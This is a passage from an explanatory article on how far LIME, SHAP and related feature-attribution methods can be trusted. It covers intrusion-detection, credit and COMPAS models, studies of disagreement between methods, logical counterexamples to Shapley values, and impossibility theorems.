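Changing a feature and running the model again is a more direct check. In the tutorial, the detector gave one benign flow a 65% probability of being malicious. When the researchers moved the flow's start time back by four weeks, the detector gave it a 94% probability of being benign. The detector had partly learned when the researchers recorded the attacks, which is useless for classifying future traffic. It also relied on the source port, a number the operating system usually assigns arbitrarily. Without these two features, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on malicious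 and benign flows, fell from 86.4% to 74.4%.

### Making the scores steadier

The simplest way to reduce sampling error is to use more samples. The noise typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. In the earlier example with scores of 0.21 and 0.19, averaging ten independent runs would reduce the share of reversals from 32% to about 7%. More samples do not help if a linear formula fits the model badly or the reference data is unsuitable.

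Fixing the seed makes an explanation reproducible, which is useful for an audit, but it doesn't make the explanation more accurate. A single run with a fixed seed still has a 32% chance of putting the two features in the wrong order, and if it does, every rerun with that seed will too.

Intervals are more informative because they show the reader which differences to ignore. For one run of the example, a 95% interval for the gap is the estimate plus or minus about 0.08, so the report should list the two features as tied. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) estimates the spread of each score from 50 runs per input. Doing this for every alert would take a lot of computation, but an engineer could do it for a sample of alerts before deployment. The interval reflects only what varies between the runs, so it will miss the effect of retraining unless the engineer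 also retrains the model.

Another option is to replace LIME's linear formula with a decision tree. In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene tested this on four intrusion detectors, with 30 runs per setting. The linear formula's R² was as low as 0.047 for XGBoost, while a decision tree reached almost 1.0 with several sampling methods. The overlap in the top ten features between runs still ranged from 0.71 in one setting with a decision tree to 0.99 in another.

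The improvement in fit is promising, but the study explained only three records. A flexible tree can also memorise the samples used to build it, so a nearly perfect R² is convincing only when measured on new samples. The usual importance scores from a tree have no sign, so an analyst can't tell from them whether a feature raised or lowered the alert score.

### Repeatable but misleading

Patel notes that an explanation method that returned the same list for every input would be perfectly stable. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a less obvious version of this problem. When LIME varies a traffic record at random, it can create records that break the rules of network traffic. For example, it may set TCP-only flags on a connection that uses another protocol, or make the average packet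 larger than the largest one.

The researchers built a version of LIME that repairs such records before they reach the model, and compared it with ordinary LIME on 12 combinations of model and dataset. In six of these, ordinary LIME chose the same top features in every run, but the repaired version's average overlap was only 0.575. The perfect repeatability therefore depended on how LIME generated its samples and could not show that the explanation was right for real traffic.

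The lower figure doesn't prove that the repaired version is better, because El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed the sampling and added the repairs at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. When they altered some features of a record, the repaired version ranked an altered feature first 15% of the time, compared with 6% for ordinary LIME. But for neural networks, it did worse than ordinary LIME on a test that replaced the top features with average values, which can itself produce impossible records.

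A feature can also score high consistently even when the model doesn't need it. In Tolay's study, XGBoost's built-in importance measure, which is separate from SHAP, was heavily concentrated on a feature called "Number". When Tolay retrained the detector without it, the F1 score on the original test set fell by only 0.00002, because other features provided nearly the same information. The median value of "Number" was exactly 10 for benign traffic and 100 for attacks. These round numbers could reflect how the dataset's creators grouped the packets, so an engineer should check the documentation before treating the feature as a sign of an attack.

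## Loan and court-risk models: when LIME and SHAP disagree

LIME and SHAP can disagree even when each gives the same explanation on every run. Two explanations of the same prediction *disagree* if they differ in their top features, the order of those features or the signs of their scores. If the prediction is a loan rejection or a defendant's risk score, someone has to decide which explanation to believe.

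Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods disagree and what people do about it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two said they almost always apply more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

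Most participants cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Sixteen also checked the order of particular pairs, such as salary and credit score. Almost nobody compared the sizes of the scores, because LIME's scores are coefficients and SHAP's are parts of a total.

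### Measuring agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose a model with four features rejects a loan application, and a plus sign means that a feature pushed towards rejection:

| Rank | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: existing debt (+) | B: missed payments (+) |
| 2 | B: missed payments (+) | A: existing debt (+) |
| 3 | C: years in current job (−) | D: size of loan (+) |
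| 4 | D: size of loan (+) | C: years in current job (−) |

Four of the measures use only the top k features. With k = 3, they compare (A+, B+, C−) with (B+, A+, D+). The other two compare the order of all four features.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top-three lists, divided by three | 2/3 |
| Sign agreement | The same, but the signs must match | 2/3 |
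| Rank agreement | The same, but the positions must match | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, but signs and positions must match | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features that both methods put in the same order, divided by all pairs | 4/6 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two full rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.6 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. Each of the four features moves by one place, so the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

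The same two explanations therefore score from 0 to 2/3. Rank agreement is especially strict because swapping the top two features loses credit for both. Krishna and colleagues also tried weighted rank agreement, which deducts less for a near miss and gives 0.44. The explanations are equivalent for a lender who only has to name the applicant's two main problems, but they conflict if the lender has to name the single most important one.

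### Results for credit and court data

Krishna and colleagues tested six methods on four datasets: two tables, a collection of news text and a set of images. One table, German Credit, has 20 features describing loan applicants. The other came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American judges use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. This second table has seven features, including age, race and number of prior crimes.

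The researchers trained a logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network on each of the two tables, then applied LIME and KernelSHAP to all eight models. The four gradient-based methods, which included saliency maps and integrated gradients, worked only on the logistic regressions and neural networks. The researchers used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

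For the COMPAS neural network, the six methods agreed somewhat better on which features belonged in the top five than on their signs or exact positions. Fourteen of the 15 possible pairs of methods gave opposing rankings, with a negative rank correlation, for multiple defendants. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on German Credit. In both datasets, the rank correlation was near zero or negative for several people in most combinations of model and method pair. Only LIME and KernelSHAP were applied to the tree-based models, and they disagreed about as much on the random forests as on the boosted trees.

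Feature agreement needs to be compared with chance. COMPAS has seven features, so two random top-five lists would have an average feature agreement of 5/7, or 0.71, and never less than 0.6. Krishna and colleagues count anything below 0.75 as a non-trivial disagreement, so a pair of methods could reach that threshold on COMPAS while agreeing barely more than chance. German Credit has 20 features, which lowers the chance level to 0.25, so the same score there would be much stronger evidence that the methods agree.

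The other two datasets gave very different results. For news text, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 over the top 11 words. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same large regions of each picture and agreed closely, with a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Gradient-based methods, which scored individual pixels, barely agreed with each other. Integrated gradients had a rank correlation of 0.001 with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered inputs. Agreement on one kind of data is therefore a poor guide to agreement on another.

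A lender might avoid some of the problem by choosing a simpler model, such as logistic regression. The methods disagreed at least as much on the neural networks as on the logistic regressions. The neural networks were also slightly less accurate, at 73% against 75% on COMPAS and 64% against 65% on German Credit.

The COMPAS models were also unrealistic. They predicted whether the commercial tool had rated a defendant high or low risk, and their inputs included whether the defendant reoffended within two years. No court could know that when it receives the risk score, and no importance score would reveal the problem. The data is still suitable for comparing explanation methods, but someone who knows how courts use risk scores would reject the models before reading any explanation of them.

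### How data scientists choose between explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed each of 25 people (24 in the first version of the paper) five pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS neural network. They told participants to assume that the model had correctly rated the defendant as high risk. About half the participants worked in industry and half in academia, and 12 had also taken part in the interviews.

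In 68% of their answers, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they had to choose between conflicting explanations, they picked KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was an option and Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, 7% of the time. In 38% of cases, they said the choice depended on something else.

Participants' reasons for their choices had little to do with the defendant or the model. A third of the reasons cited a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another 23% said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. In 32%, participants chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. This is risky when checking a model, because an explanation that shows a strange or biased rule will look less plausible than one that doesn't.

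The researchers also asked how participants resolve disagreements in their own work. According to the paper's summary, 86% either used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do. That is 12 of the 14 people who said they encountered disagreement at work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documentation, and five had no clear way to decide. Only two proposed measuring fidelity. This sample is too small to give a reliable percentage for the profession.

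Using only one method avoids the conflict, but people can still misread its scores. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools and surveyed another 197. The tools were the SHAP software and one that produced generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature so that people can read the model directly. Many participants trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. A loan officer or judge, who doesn't build models for a living, would probably need more help with a SHAP plot. When two explanations conflict, the reader at least has a reason to ask what the scores mean.

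### Different answers to different questions

The main reply to the disagreement problem is that the methods measure different things, as they did for the suspicious login. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, all approximate the complex model with a simpler function around one input. They differ in the *neighbourhood*, the set of altered inputs over which the approximation should hold, and in the *loss*, the way they measure its errors.

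Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method can be the best in every neighbourhood. A made-up credit model shows why. The applicant has four existing accounts, and the model's estimate of risk depends on the number of accounts like this:

| Existing accounts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

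A method that considers only small changes compares four accounts with three and gives the number of accounts a positive score, because the fourth account raises the risk by 0.05. SHAP with a reference of no accounts compares a risk of 0.30 for four accounts with 0.50 for none and gives a score of −0.20. Both scores are correct, although their signs are opposite, as they were for the bankruptcy in the interview.

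Neither approximation is accurate in the other's neighbourhood. A straight line through the model's predictions for three and four accounts gives a risk of 0.10 for someone with none, but the model predicts 0.50. A line through its predictions for zero and four accounts gives 0.35 for someone with three, but the model predicts 0.25.

The results from Krishna and colleagues fit this account. Saliency maps agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and both measure how fast the output changes near the input. Integrated gradients agreed strongly with Gradient × Input, and both also account for the size of the feature. Methods from different groups disagreed much more. We would not expect such a clear pattern if the disagreements were mainly due to random error.

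This helps a practitioner with a specific question. An applicant who wants to know whether closing an account would lower the estimated risk needs the local comparison. A lender who wants to know why this applicant looks safer than people with no credit history needs the comparison with zero accounts. One participant in the study of conflicting explanations similarly said that the choice depends on whether the user cares about a baseline individual or the model's immediate local behaviour.

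It helps much less when the question is as vague as "why did the model reject this person?" Several comparisons could answer that, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one. A lender should therefore choose the comparison before looking at the scores. Otherwise it could run several methods and report whichever explanation is most convenient.

Han and colleagues also suggest choosing the method that is most faithful to the model over the inputs of interest. But there are many ways to measure faithfulness. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) compares such measures on tabular data and finds that they conflict too, so a user may have to choose between conflicting measures instead of conflicting explanations.

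### Four methods on one alert model

A study of security alerts shows how far such measurements can settle the choice. In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Vaarandi and colleagues (2025) used 60 days of alerts from the security team at Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) in Estonia. They trained a neural network to separate important alerts from irrelevant ones, which classified more than 99% of the test alerts correctly. They then explained its predictions for 2,000 alerts with LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

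TalTech's analysts had named five features they consider essential for judging an alert, including how often its detection rule fires per day and whether a clustering program had marked it as unusual. The researchers counted how many of these appeared in each method's top five. This is the same calculation as feature agreement, with the analysts' list in place of a second explanation.

| | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
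|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Monotonicity | 59.6% | 64.5% | 73.7% | 78.4% |
| Sensitivity to small changes (lower is better) | 0.362 | 0.025 | 0.177 | 0.001 |
| Agreement with the analysts' five features | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The first two rows measure faithfulness. For the first, the researchers replaced random groups of features with baseline values and checked whether groups with higher total scores changed the output more. For the second, they added features one at a time and checked whether the model's confidence rose in line with the scores. LIME narrowly beats SHAP on the first measure but loses to it on the second. Integrated gradients comes last on the first measure but second-best on the other.

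DeepLIFT performs best on both measures, so it is the clear choice for engineers with access to the network's internals, but the results don't clearly favor either LIME or SHAP for engineers limited to those two. DeepLIFT's lead over SHAP is odd because the researchers used a version of SHAP for neural networks that builds on DeepLIFT. Different reference data could explain part of the gap.

Kalakoti and colleagues describe the match with the analysts' features as strong. LIME and SHAP each found only about half of the analysts' five features, though this is well above chance because the network used more than 30. The study does not report how often the two methods found the same ones. For one important alert, both highlighted how closely its rule number matched those of related alerts. LIME also emphasised the clustering label and the rule's daily frequency, while SHAP emphasised the port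 numbers at each end of the connection.

An explanation that matches the experts' view may still be wrong about the model, as with the buffer overflow in the malware studies. If the network had relied on port numbers, an accurate explanation would have scored badly on this measure.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Another response is to change the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks to make accurate predictions and to produce similar explanations from two methods. They minimised a combination of the two goals:

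loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much agreement matters. The disagreement term falls as the two lists of scores become more correlated in both rank and raw value. The researchers compared saliency maps with integrated gradients during training because the procedure requires differentiable explanations.

The experiments used three tabular datasets, on bank marketing, Californian housing and electricity. On the housing data, with λ at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between saliency maps and integrated gradients rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods not used in the training, including LIME and SHAP. For LIME and SmoothGrad, it rose from 56% to 79%. On the electricity data, increasing agreement lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. All the networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

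The training worked partly by making the networks more nearly linear as λ rose. In a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the gradient at the input, which a saliency map uses, equals the average gradient between the reference input and that input, which integrated gradients use. Linearity can't be the whole explanation, because another technique that made the networks more linear barely improved agreement.

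Schwarzschild and colleagues worried that the networks might have learned to produce agreement by making the explanations meaningless. To test this, they added random features with no predictive value. On the electricity data, LIME put at least one of these in its top five for 11.8% of inputs with ordinary training and 9.1% with agreement training. This is reassuring, but the test is easy because a method only has to separate useless features from useful ones. It doesn't check whether the useful features are in the right order, which a loan applicant needs to know.

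When a model is trained so that explanation methods agree, their agreement is still weak evidence that an explanation is correct. The training produces a new model, so it does not show which explanation of the original model was right. Agreement between two methods is also convincing only if they could easily have disagreed, and the training makes disagreement less likely.

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose a model has seven features, and each method identifies the most important one 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other six at random. If their errors are independent, both are right in 36% of cases and both make the same mistake in about 2.7%, so when they agree, they are right 93% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they agree every time but are right only 60% of the time.

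Real methods lie in between. LIME and KernelSHAP work in similar ways, so unrealistic inputs could mislead both. Training for agreement could also make the methods' errors more similar. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that agreement alone does not make a model more interpretable, and they did not test whether people make better decisions with the retrained models.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that an explanation of one prediction gives no information about a complex model's decision rule unless the developer also guarantees that the rule is simple or that the explanation stays stable for similar inputs. Without such a guarantee, a score of +0.05 at four accounts in the account example is compatible with any level of risk at one account, and a second method that returns the same score doesn't narrow that range. The paper therefore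 questions whether current local methods are suitable for audits under the European Union's AI Act. The standard is strict, but an auditor who can query the model can partly meet it by changing the inputs and checking how far the explanation holds.

### A 91.4% agreement between two different models

Pandey, Singh and Pathak (2026) report much higher agreement between LIME and SHAP in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*. They built a system that keeps checking users of Amazon's cloud service after they log in. It scores each action using eight features, such as the reputation of the internet address and the time of the login. They report that the two methods agreed on the top three features in 91.4% of 500 high-risk cases.

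Pandey and colleagues applied SHAP to an XGBoost model trained on labelled examples of safe and risky activity, and LIME to an Isolation Forest, which learns without labels and flags records that look unusual. Because the models were different, the figure cannot show how well LIME and SHAP agree about a prediction. Pandey and colleagues interpret it as evidence that explanations are consistent across types of model, which is closer to what they measured.

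Even that conclusion is doubtful, because the 8,500 records were synthetic. The researchers assigned the labels according to ranges of a risk score, which is mainly a weighted sum of the same eight features. The three features with the largest weights, address reputation (0.22), login time (0.18) and the rate of requests (0.17), are also the three that SHAP ranked highest on average. If they dominate most of the high-risk records, two methods could agree simply because of how the data was generated.

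Pandey and colleagues used LIME for the Isolation Forest because they considered SHAP's tree-based version incompatible with it. They could have run KernelSHAP, which works with any model, on the same 500 cases. They could also have checked how often LIME's top three features matched a fixed list of the three features with the largest weights. If the fixed list had also matched about 91% of the time, the agreement would have shown only that the same three features dominate the data.

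## Simple logical rules: high scores for irrelevant features

When two explanations of a loan rejection conflict, it is hard to prove either one wrong because the model has too many possible inputs to check. A rule with two or four yes/no features has so few inputs that a researcher can list them all and prove which features matter to a prediction. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) used such rules to argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead, because they can be higher for a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction than for one that determines it.

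### Sufficient reasons and irrelevant features

Suppose a scanner raises an alert if a file has a known bad hash (a digital fingerprint that matches known malware) or contacts a suspicious server:

alert = H OR C

H is 1 if the file has the hash, and C is 1 if it contacts the server. This file has the hash but does not contact the server, so H = 1, C = 0, and the alert fires.

A *sufficient reason* is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever the values of the other features. The set is minimal if removing any value from it would break that guarantee. For this file, H = 1 is a sufficient reason because any file with the hash triggers the alert. C = 0 is not, because a file that makes no contact may or may not have the hash. The two values together guarantee the alert, but the set is not minimal because H = 1 is enough on its own.

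A feature is *irrelevant* to a prediction if it appears in no sufficient reason for that prediction, so contact is irrelevant here. It can still be relevant to other predictions. If a file had the hash and also contacted the server, either fact alone would be a sufficient reason, and both features would be relevant.

An analyst might instead ask which changes would stop the alert. For this file, removing the hash is enough, and contact is again irrelevant. The answers to the two questions always involve the same features. A feature that appears in no sufficient reason also appears in no minimal set of changes that could reverse the prediction.

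### Shapley values for the hash rule

When only some features are known, Huang and Marques-Silva take the model's score to be the average output over all inputs that match the known values. If H and C are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the averages are:

| Known values | Matching inputs (H, C) | Average alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 3/4 |
| H = 1 | (1,0), (1,1) | 1 |
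| C = 0 | (0,0), (1,0) | 1/2 |
| H = 1 and C = 0 | (1,0) | 1 |

There are only two orders in which to add the features:

| Order | Hash adds | Contact adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hash, then contact | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Contact, then hash | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3/8 | −1/8 |

The scores add up to 1/4, the difference between the prediction of 1 and the overall average of 3/4, as they should. Contact is irrelevant to the alert, but its score is a third the size of the hash's.

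### An irrelevant feature with the largest score

In the hash example, the relevant feature at least ranks first. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a decision tree where the relevant feature doesn't rank first. The tree has four features, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1.

For example, a plant alarm might sound if maintenance mode is off and exactly one of three valves is open. Maintenance mode is currently off, all three valves are closed and the alarm is silent. The only sufficient reason for the silence is that all three valves are closed. Maintenance mode is irrelevant because the alarm stays silent while the valves are closed, whether the mode is on or off.

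The alarm sounds for three of the 16 possible inputs, so its average is 3/16 when nothing is known. The Shapley value for maintenance mode depends on how many valves are already known to be closed when we learn that the mode is off:

| Valves already known | Average alarm before | Average alarm after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
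| Three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row covers a quarter of all the orders, so the score is the average of the four changes, 11/64 or about 0.172. The same calculation gives each valve a score of about −0.120. The irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score because the first three rows include situations where a valve is open and maintenance mode does matter.

The opposite error also occurs. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with two yes/no features and a numerical output:

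| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both features are 1, feature 1 alone fixes the output at 1, yet its Shapley value is zero. Learning feature 1 first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, while learning it second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, and the two changes cancel out. Feature 2 is irrelevant but gets a score of 0.25.

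### How common the errors are

Marques-Silva and Huang checked every possible rule with four yes/no features except the two that always give the same output. That left 65,534 rules with 16 possible inputs each.

| Error | Rules in which it occurs for at least one input |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one | 61.72% |
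| The same, and both scores have the same sign | 11.65% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score of all | 1.90% |

A rule counts toward these percentages if an error occurs for just one of its 16 inputs, so errors are less frequent among individual predictions than the percentages suggest. An irrelevant feature had the largest score in 1,664 of about 1.05 million predictions, or roughly one in 630, and outscored a relevant feature in at most 10% of predictions.

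It is hard to say what these figures imply for real detectors, because the experiment weights all rules equally and most of them are arbitrary combinations that nobody would use. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that rules with these errors exist for any number of features above two or three, so the problem is not limited to tiny examples. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models with a limit on how fast their output can change. Neither paper shows how often the errors occur in models that people actually train.

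The SHAP software can introduce further errors. "The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability" compares its output with exact Shapley values for small classifiers and reports that the two almost never ranked the features in the same order. Different reference data could explain some of the disagreement, since the exact calculation weights every possible input equally.

### A correct answer to a different question

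In defence of SHAP, the score of −1/8 for contact accurately describes the rule. Someone who knows nothing about a file should expect an alert 75% of the time, and 50% of the time after learning only that the file makes no contact. The score is negative because the absence of contact is evidence against an alert. Similarly, learning that maintenance mode is off makes an alarm more likely if nobody has checked all the valves.

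Shapley values measure how much each feature shifts the model's expected output, on average. An analyst who wants to know whether the alert would still fire if the file contacted the server needs the sufficient reason, which identifies the features that guarantee the prediction. Contact doesn't affect whether this alert fires, although its Shapley value of −1/8 could suggest that it does.

Marques-Silva and Huang reply that advocates of Shapley values promised more than this. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero. But the underlying mathematical property covers only features that never affect the output. Contact does affect it for files without the hash, so its non-zero score doesn't violate that property. The examples therefore refute the common reading of a large score as proof that the feature mattered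 to this prediction, but not the mathematics of Shapley values.

The signs of the scores sometimes help. In the plant example, the valves have negative scores, which point towards silence, and maintenance mode has a positive one, so a reader looking only for reasons for the silence would correctly pick the valves. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because maintenance mode plays no role in setting or changing the prediction. A stronger objection is that, according to their table, an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one of the same sign in 11.65% of rules.

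The choice of reference data also matters. Few real files have a known bad hash, so it is unrealistic to treat 0 and 1 as equally likely. These are the Shapley values for the same file with four different references:

| Reference | Hash | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature equally likely to be 0 or 1 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 1% of files have the hash and 2% contact the server, independently | 0.980 | −0.010 |
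| A file with no hash and no contact | 1 | 0 |
| A file with no hash that contacts the server | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With realistic frequencies, the score for contact is almost zero, and with a clean file as the reference it is exactly zero. But if the reference is a file that contacts the server, contact gets as large a score as the hash. A sensible reference can reduce the problem, though Létoffé and colleagues argue that using a reference does not remove it in general.

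Sufficient reasons also have limitations. They classify each feature only as relevant or irrelevant, so a feature that matters in one combination out of a million is treated the same as one that matters in half of them. They can also be hard to compute. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) reports that by 2022 there were fast algorithms for decision trees and practical ones for random forests and boosted trees, but the computation was still impractical for neural networks.

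"Irrelevant" can also mean having no statistical association with what the model is meant to detect. For example, a model that detects faults might clean up one sensor's reading by using a second sensor that records only background noise. The noise has no statistical association with the fault, but *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that both LIME and SHAP give such features non-zero scores. The model does use the feature, so the score misleads only someone who takes it to mean that the feature is associated with the fault.

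### Shapley values based on sufficiency

Létoffé and colleagues do not want to abandon Shapley values. They blame the errors on the definition of v(S), the score when only the features in S are known, and propose replacing the average output with a test of sufficiency:

v(S) = 1 if the values of the features in S fix the prediction, and 0 otherwise

The idea comes from the study of voting power, where a voter gets credit for turning a losing coalition into a winning one. In the hash example, v is 1 for sets of features that include the hash and 0 for those that don't. Whichever feature is added first, the hash adds 1 and contact adds 0, so their scores are 1 and 0. In the plant example, the prediction is fixed only once all three valves are known, so each valve gets 1/3 and maintenance mode gets 0.

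Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's new score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. The new scores also do not depend on which numbers represent the classes. Ordinary Shapley values do, as Marques-Silva shows with a tree that can output 0, 1, 4 or 7. For one input with an output of 1, the only relevant feature has an ordinary Shapley value of zero. Replacing the outputs 4 and 7 with 2 and 3 changes that value to 0.278, although the sufficient reason is the same. This change is meaningless if the numbers are just codes for malware families. But if they are quantities such as expected losses, a score that responds to them is useful, and the new definition discards that information.

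The new scores are never negative, so an analyst cannot learn from them that the absence of contact counted against the alert. They are also harder to compute. For some families of logical circuits, fast algorithms exist for ordinary Shapley values, but computing the new scores is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case.

Létoffé and colleagues therefore also suggest a change that takes less computation, called sSHAP. It replaces the classifier's output with 1 if the class matches the original prediction and 0 if it doesn't, then runs ordinary SHAP. They tested it on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of these inputs, and sSHAP did so for none.

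However, the six trees had more than two classes. For a yes/no rule, sSHAP changes at most the signs of the scores. If the prediction is 1, as in the hash example, the replacement is identical to the original rule and the scores do not change. If the prediction is 0, as in the plant example, the signs flip, so maintenance mode would still have the largest absolute score.

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) uses a sample of inputs to make the sufficiency-based scores practical for larger models. Its program, nuSHAP, treats a set of values as sufficient if no row in the sample has those values and a different prediction. It then averages over random orders of the features until each score has a 98.5% chance of being within 0.0015 of the exact value for that sample.

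That guarantee applies only to the sample, not to the model. If the sample for the hash rule contained no file with H = 0 and C = 0, every row would be an alert. The sample would then contain no evidence that the hash was needed, and the program would give it a score of zero. The risk is greater with many features, because a sample then contains only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

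Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on the same 50 predictions from each of ten tabular datasets and the same 20 images of handwritten digits. They found essentially no correlation between the two rankings when the comparison gave most weight to the top few features. This is strong evidence that the choice of question matters in practice, but it doesn't show that SHAP miscalculated its own scores, because the two programs estimate different quantities.

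### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The logical examples show that a score can mislead about one prediction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, ask whether scores can reveal how a model would respond if the input changed slightly. Their main theorem has four conditions:

- **The method is complete.** Its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the reference data.
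- **The method is linear.** If a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- **The inputs are continuous.** They are measurements such as durations or temperatures, not just yes/no values.
- **The class of possible models is moderately rich.** Neural networks easily satisfy this condition.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Under these conditions, no procedure for reading the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing when someone uses it to infer the model's behaviour near the input. In statistical terms, suppose an auditor uses the scores to test whether a model has some local property:

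sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the property when the model has it, and specificity is the probability of reporting its absence when the model lacks it. Both refer to the worst case among the possible models. A coin toss reaches the limit because it scores 0.5 on each.

A made-up example with a single feature shows how this can happen. Three detectors score a five-minute connection by its length. Half the reference connections last zero minutes and half last ten.

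| Length in minutes | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Detector B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Detector C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The average reference score is 0.4 for all three detectors, so SHAP gives the length a score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in each case. But a slightly longer connection would raise the alert score with detector A, lower it with B and leave it unchanged with C.

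The theorem therefore rules out relying on the scores alone to predict how the output will respond to a small change in a feature, to offer *recourse* (telling a rejected loan applicant what to change to get a better result), or to check whether the model is locally sensitive to a feature that should not matter, such as the recording artifacts in the malware studies. Detector C shows that a feature can have a high score even when the model is not locally sensitive to it.

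Because of its conditions, the theorem also doesn't apply to the hash rule, which has only yes/no inputs, or to someone who knows that the model is linear. In a linear model, a positive SHAP score for an above-average value means that raising the feature raises the output. The theorem doesn't cover LIME and saliency maps either, because their scores need not add up to the required total, but this doesn't prove that those methods work.

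*The Attribution Impossibility* proves a related result about rankings meant to hold across retrained models. Retraining can swap the ranks of two features with overlapping information, as it did for the intrusion detectors. When this happens, no single ranking can be faithful to every model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. An engineer can keep the ranking stable by reporting the two features as tied, but it then won't show which matters more to a particular model.

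Engineers can still test the model directly. In the example, running each detector on connections of four and six minutes is enough to tell all three apart. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on inputs that answer it. Such tests can be quick. A detector that needs a thousandth of a second per input would finish 20,000 evaluations in 20 seconds. Drichel and Meyer's experiment with the "www." prefix was a test of this kind.

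## Business research data: importance read as cause

Running a detector on extra inputs shows how the model responds to them, but not whether what those inputs measure affects anything outside the model. Business researchers study customers, prices or employees, so they usually want to know about these real-world effects, and many infer them from LIME or SHAP scores.

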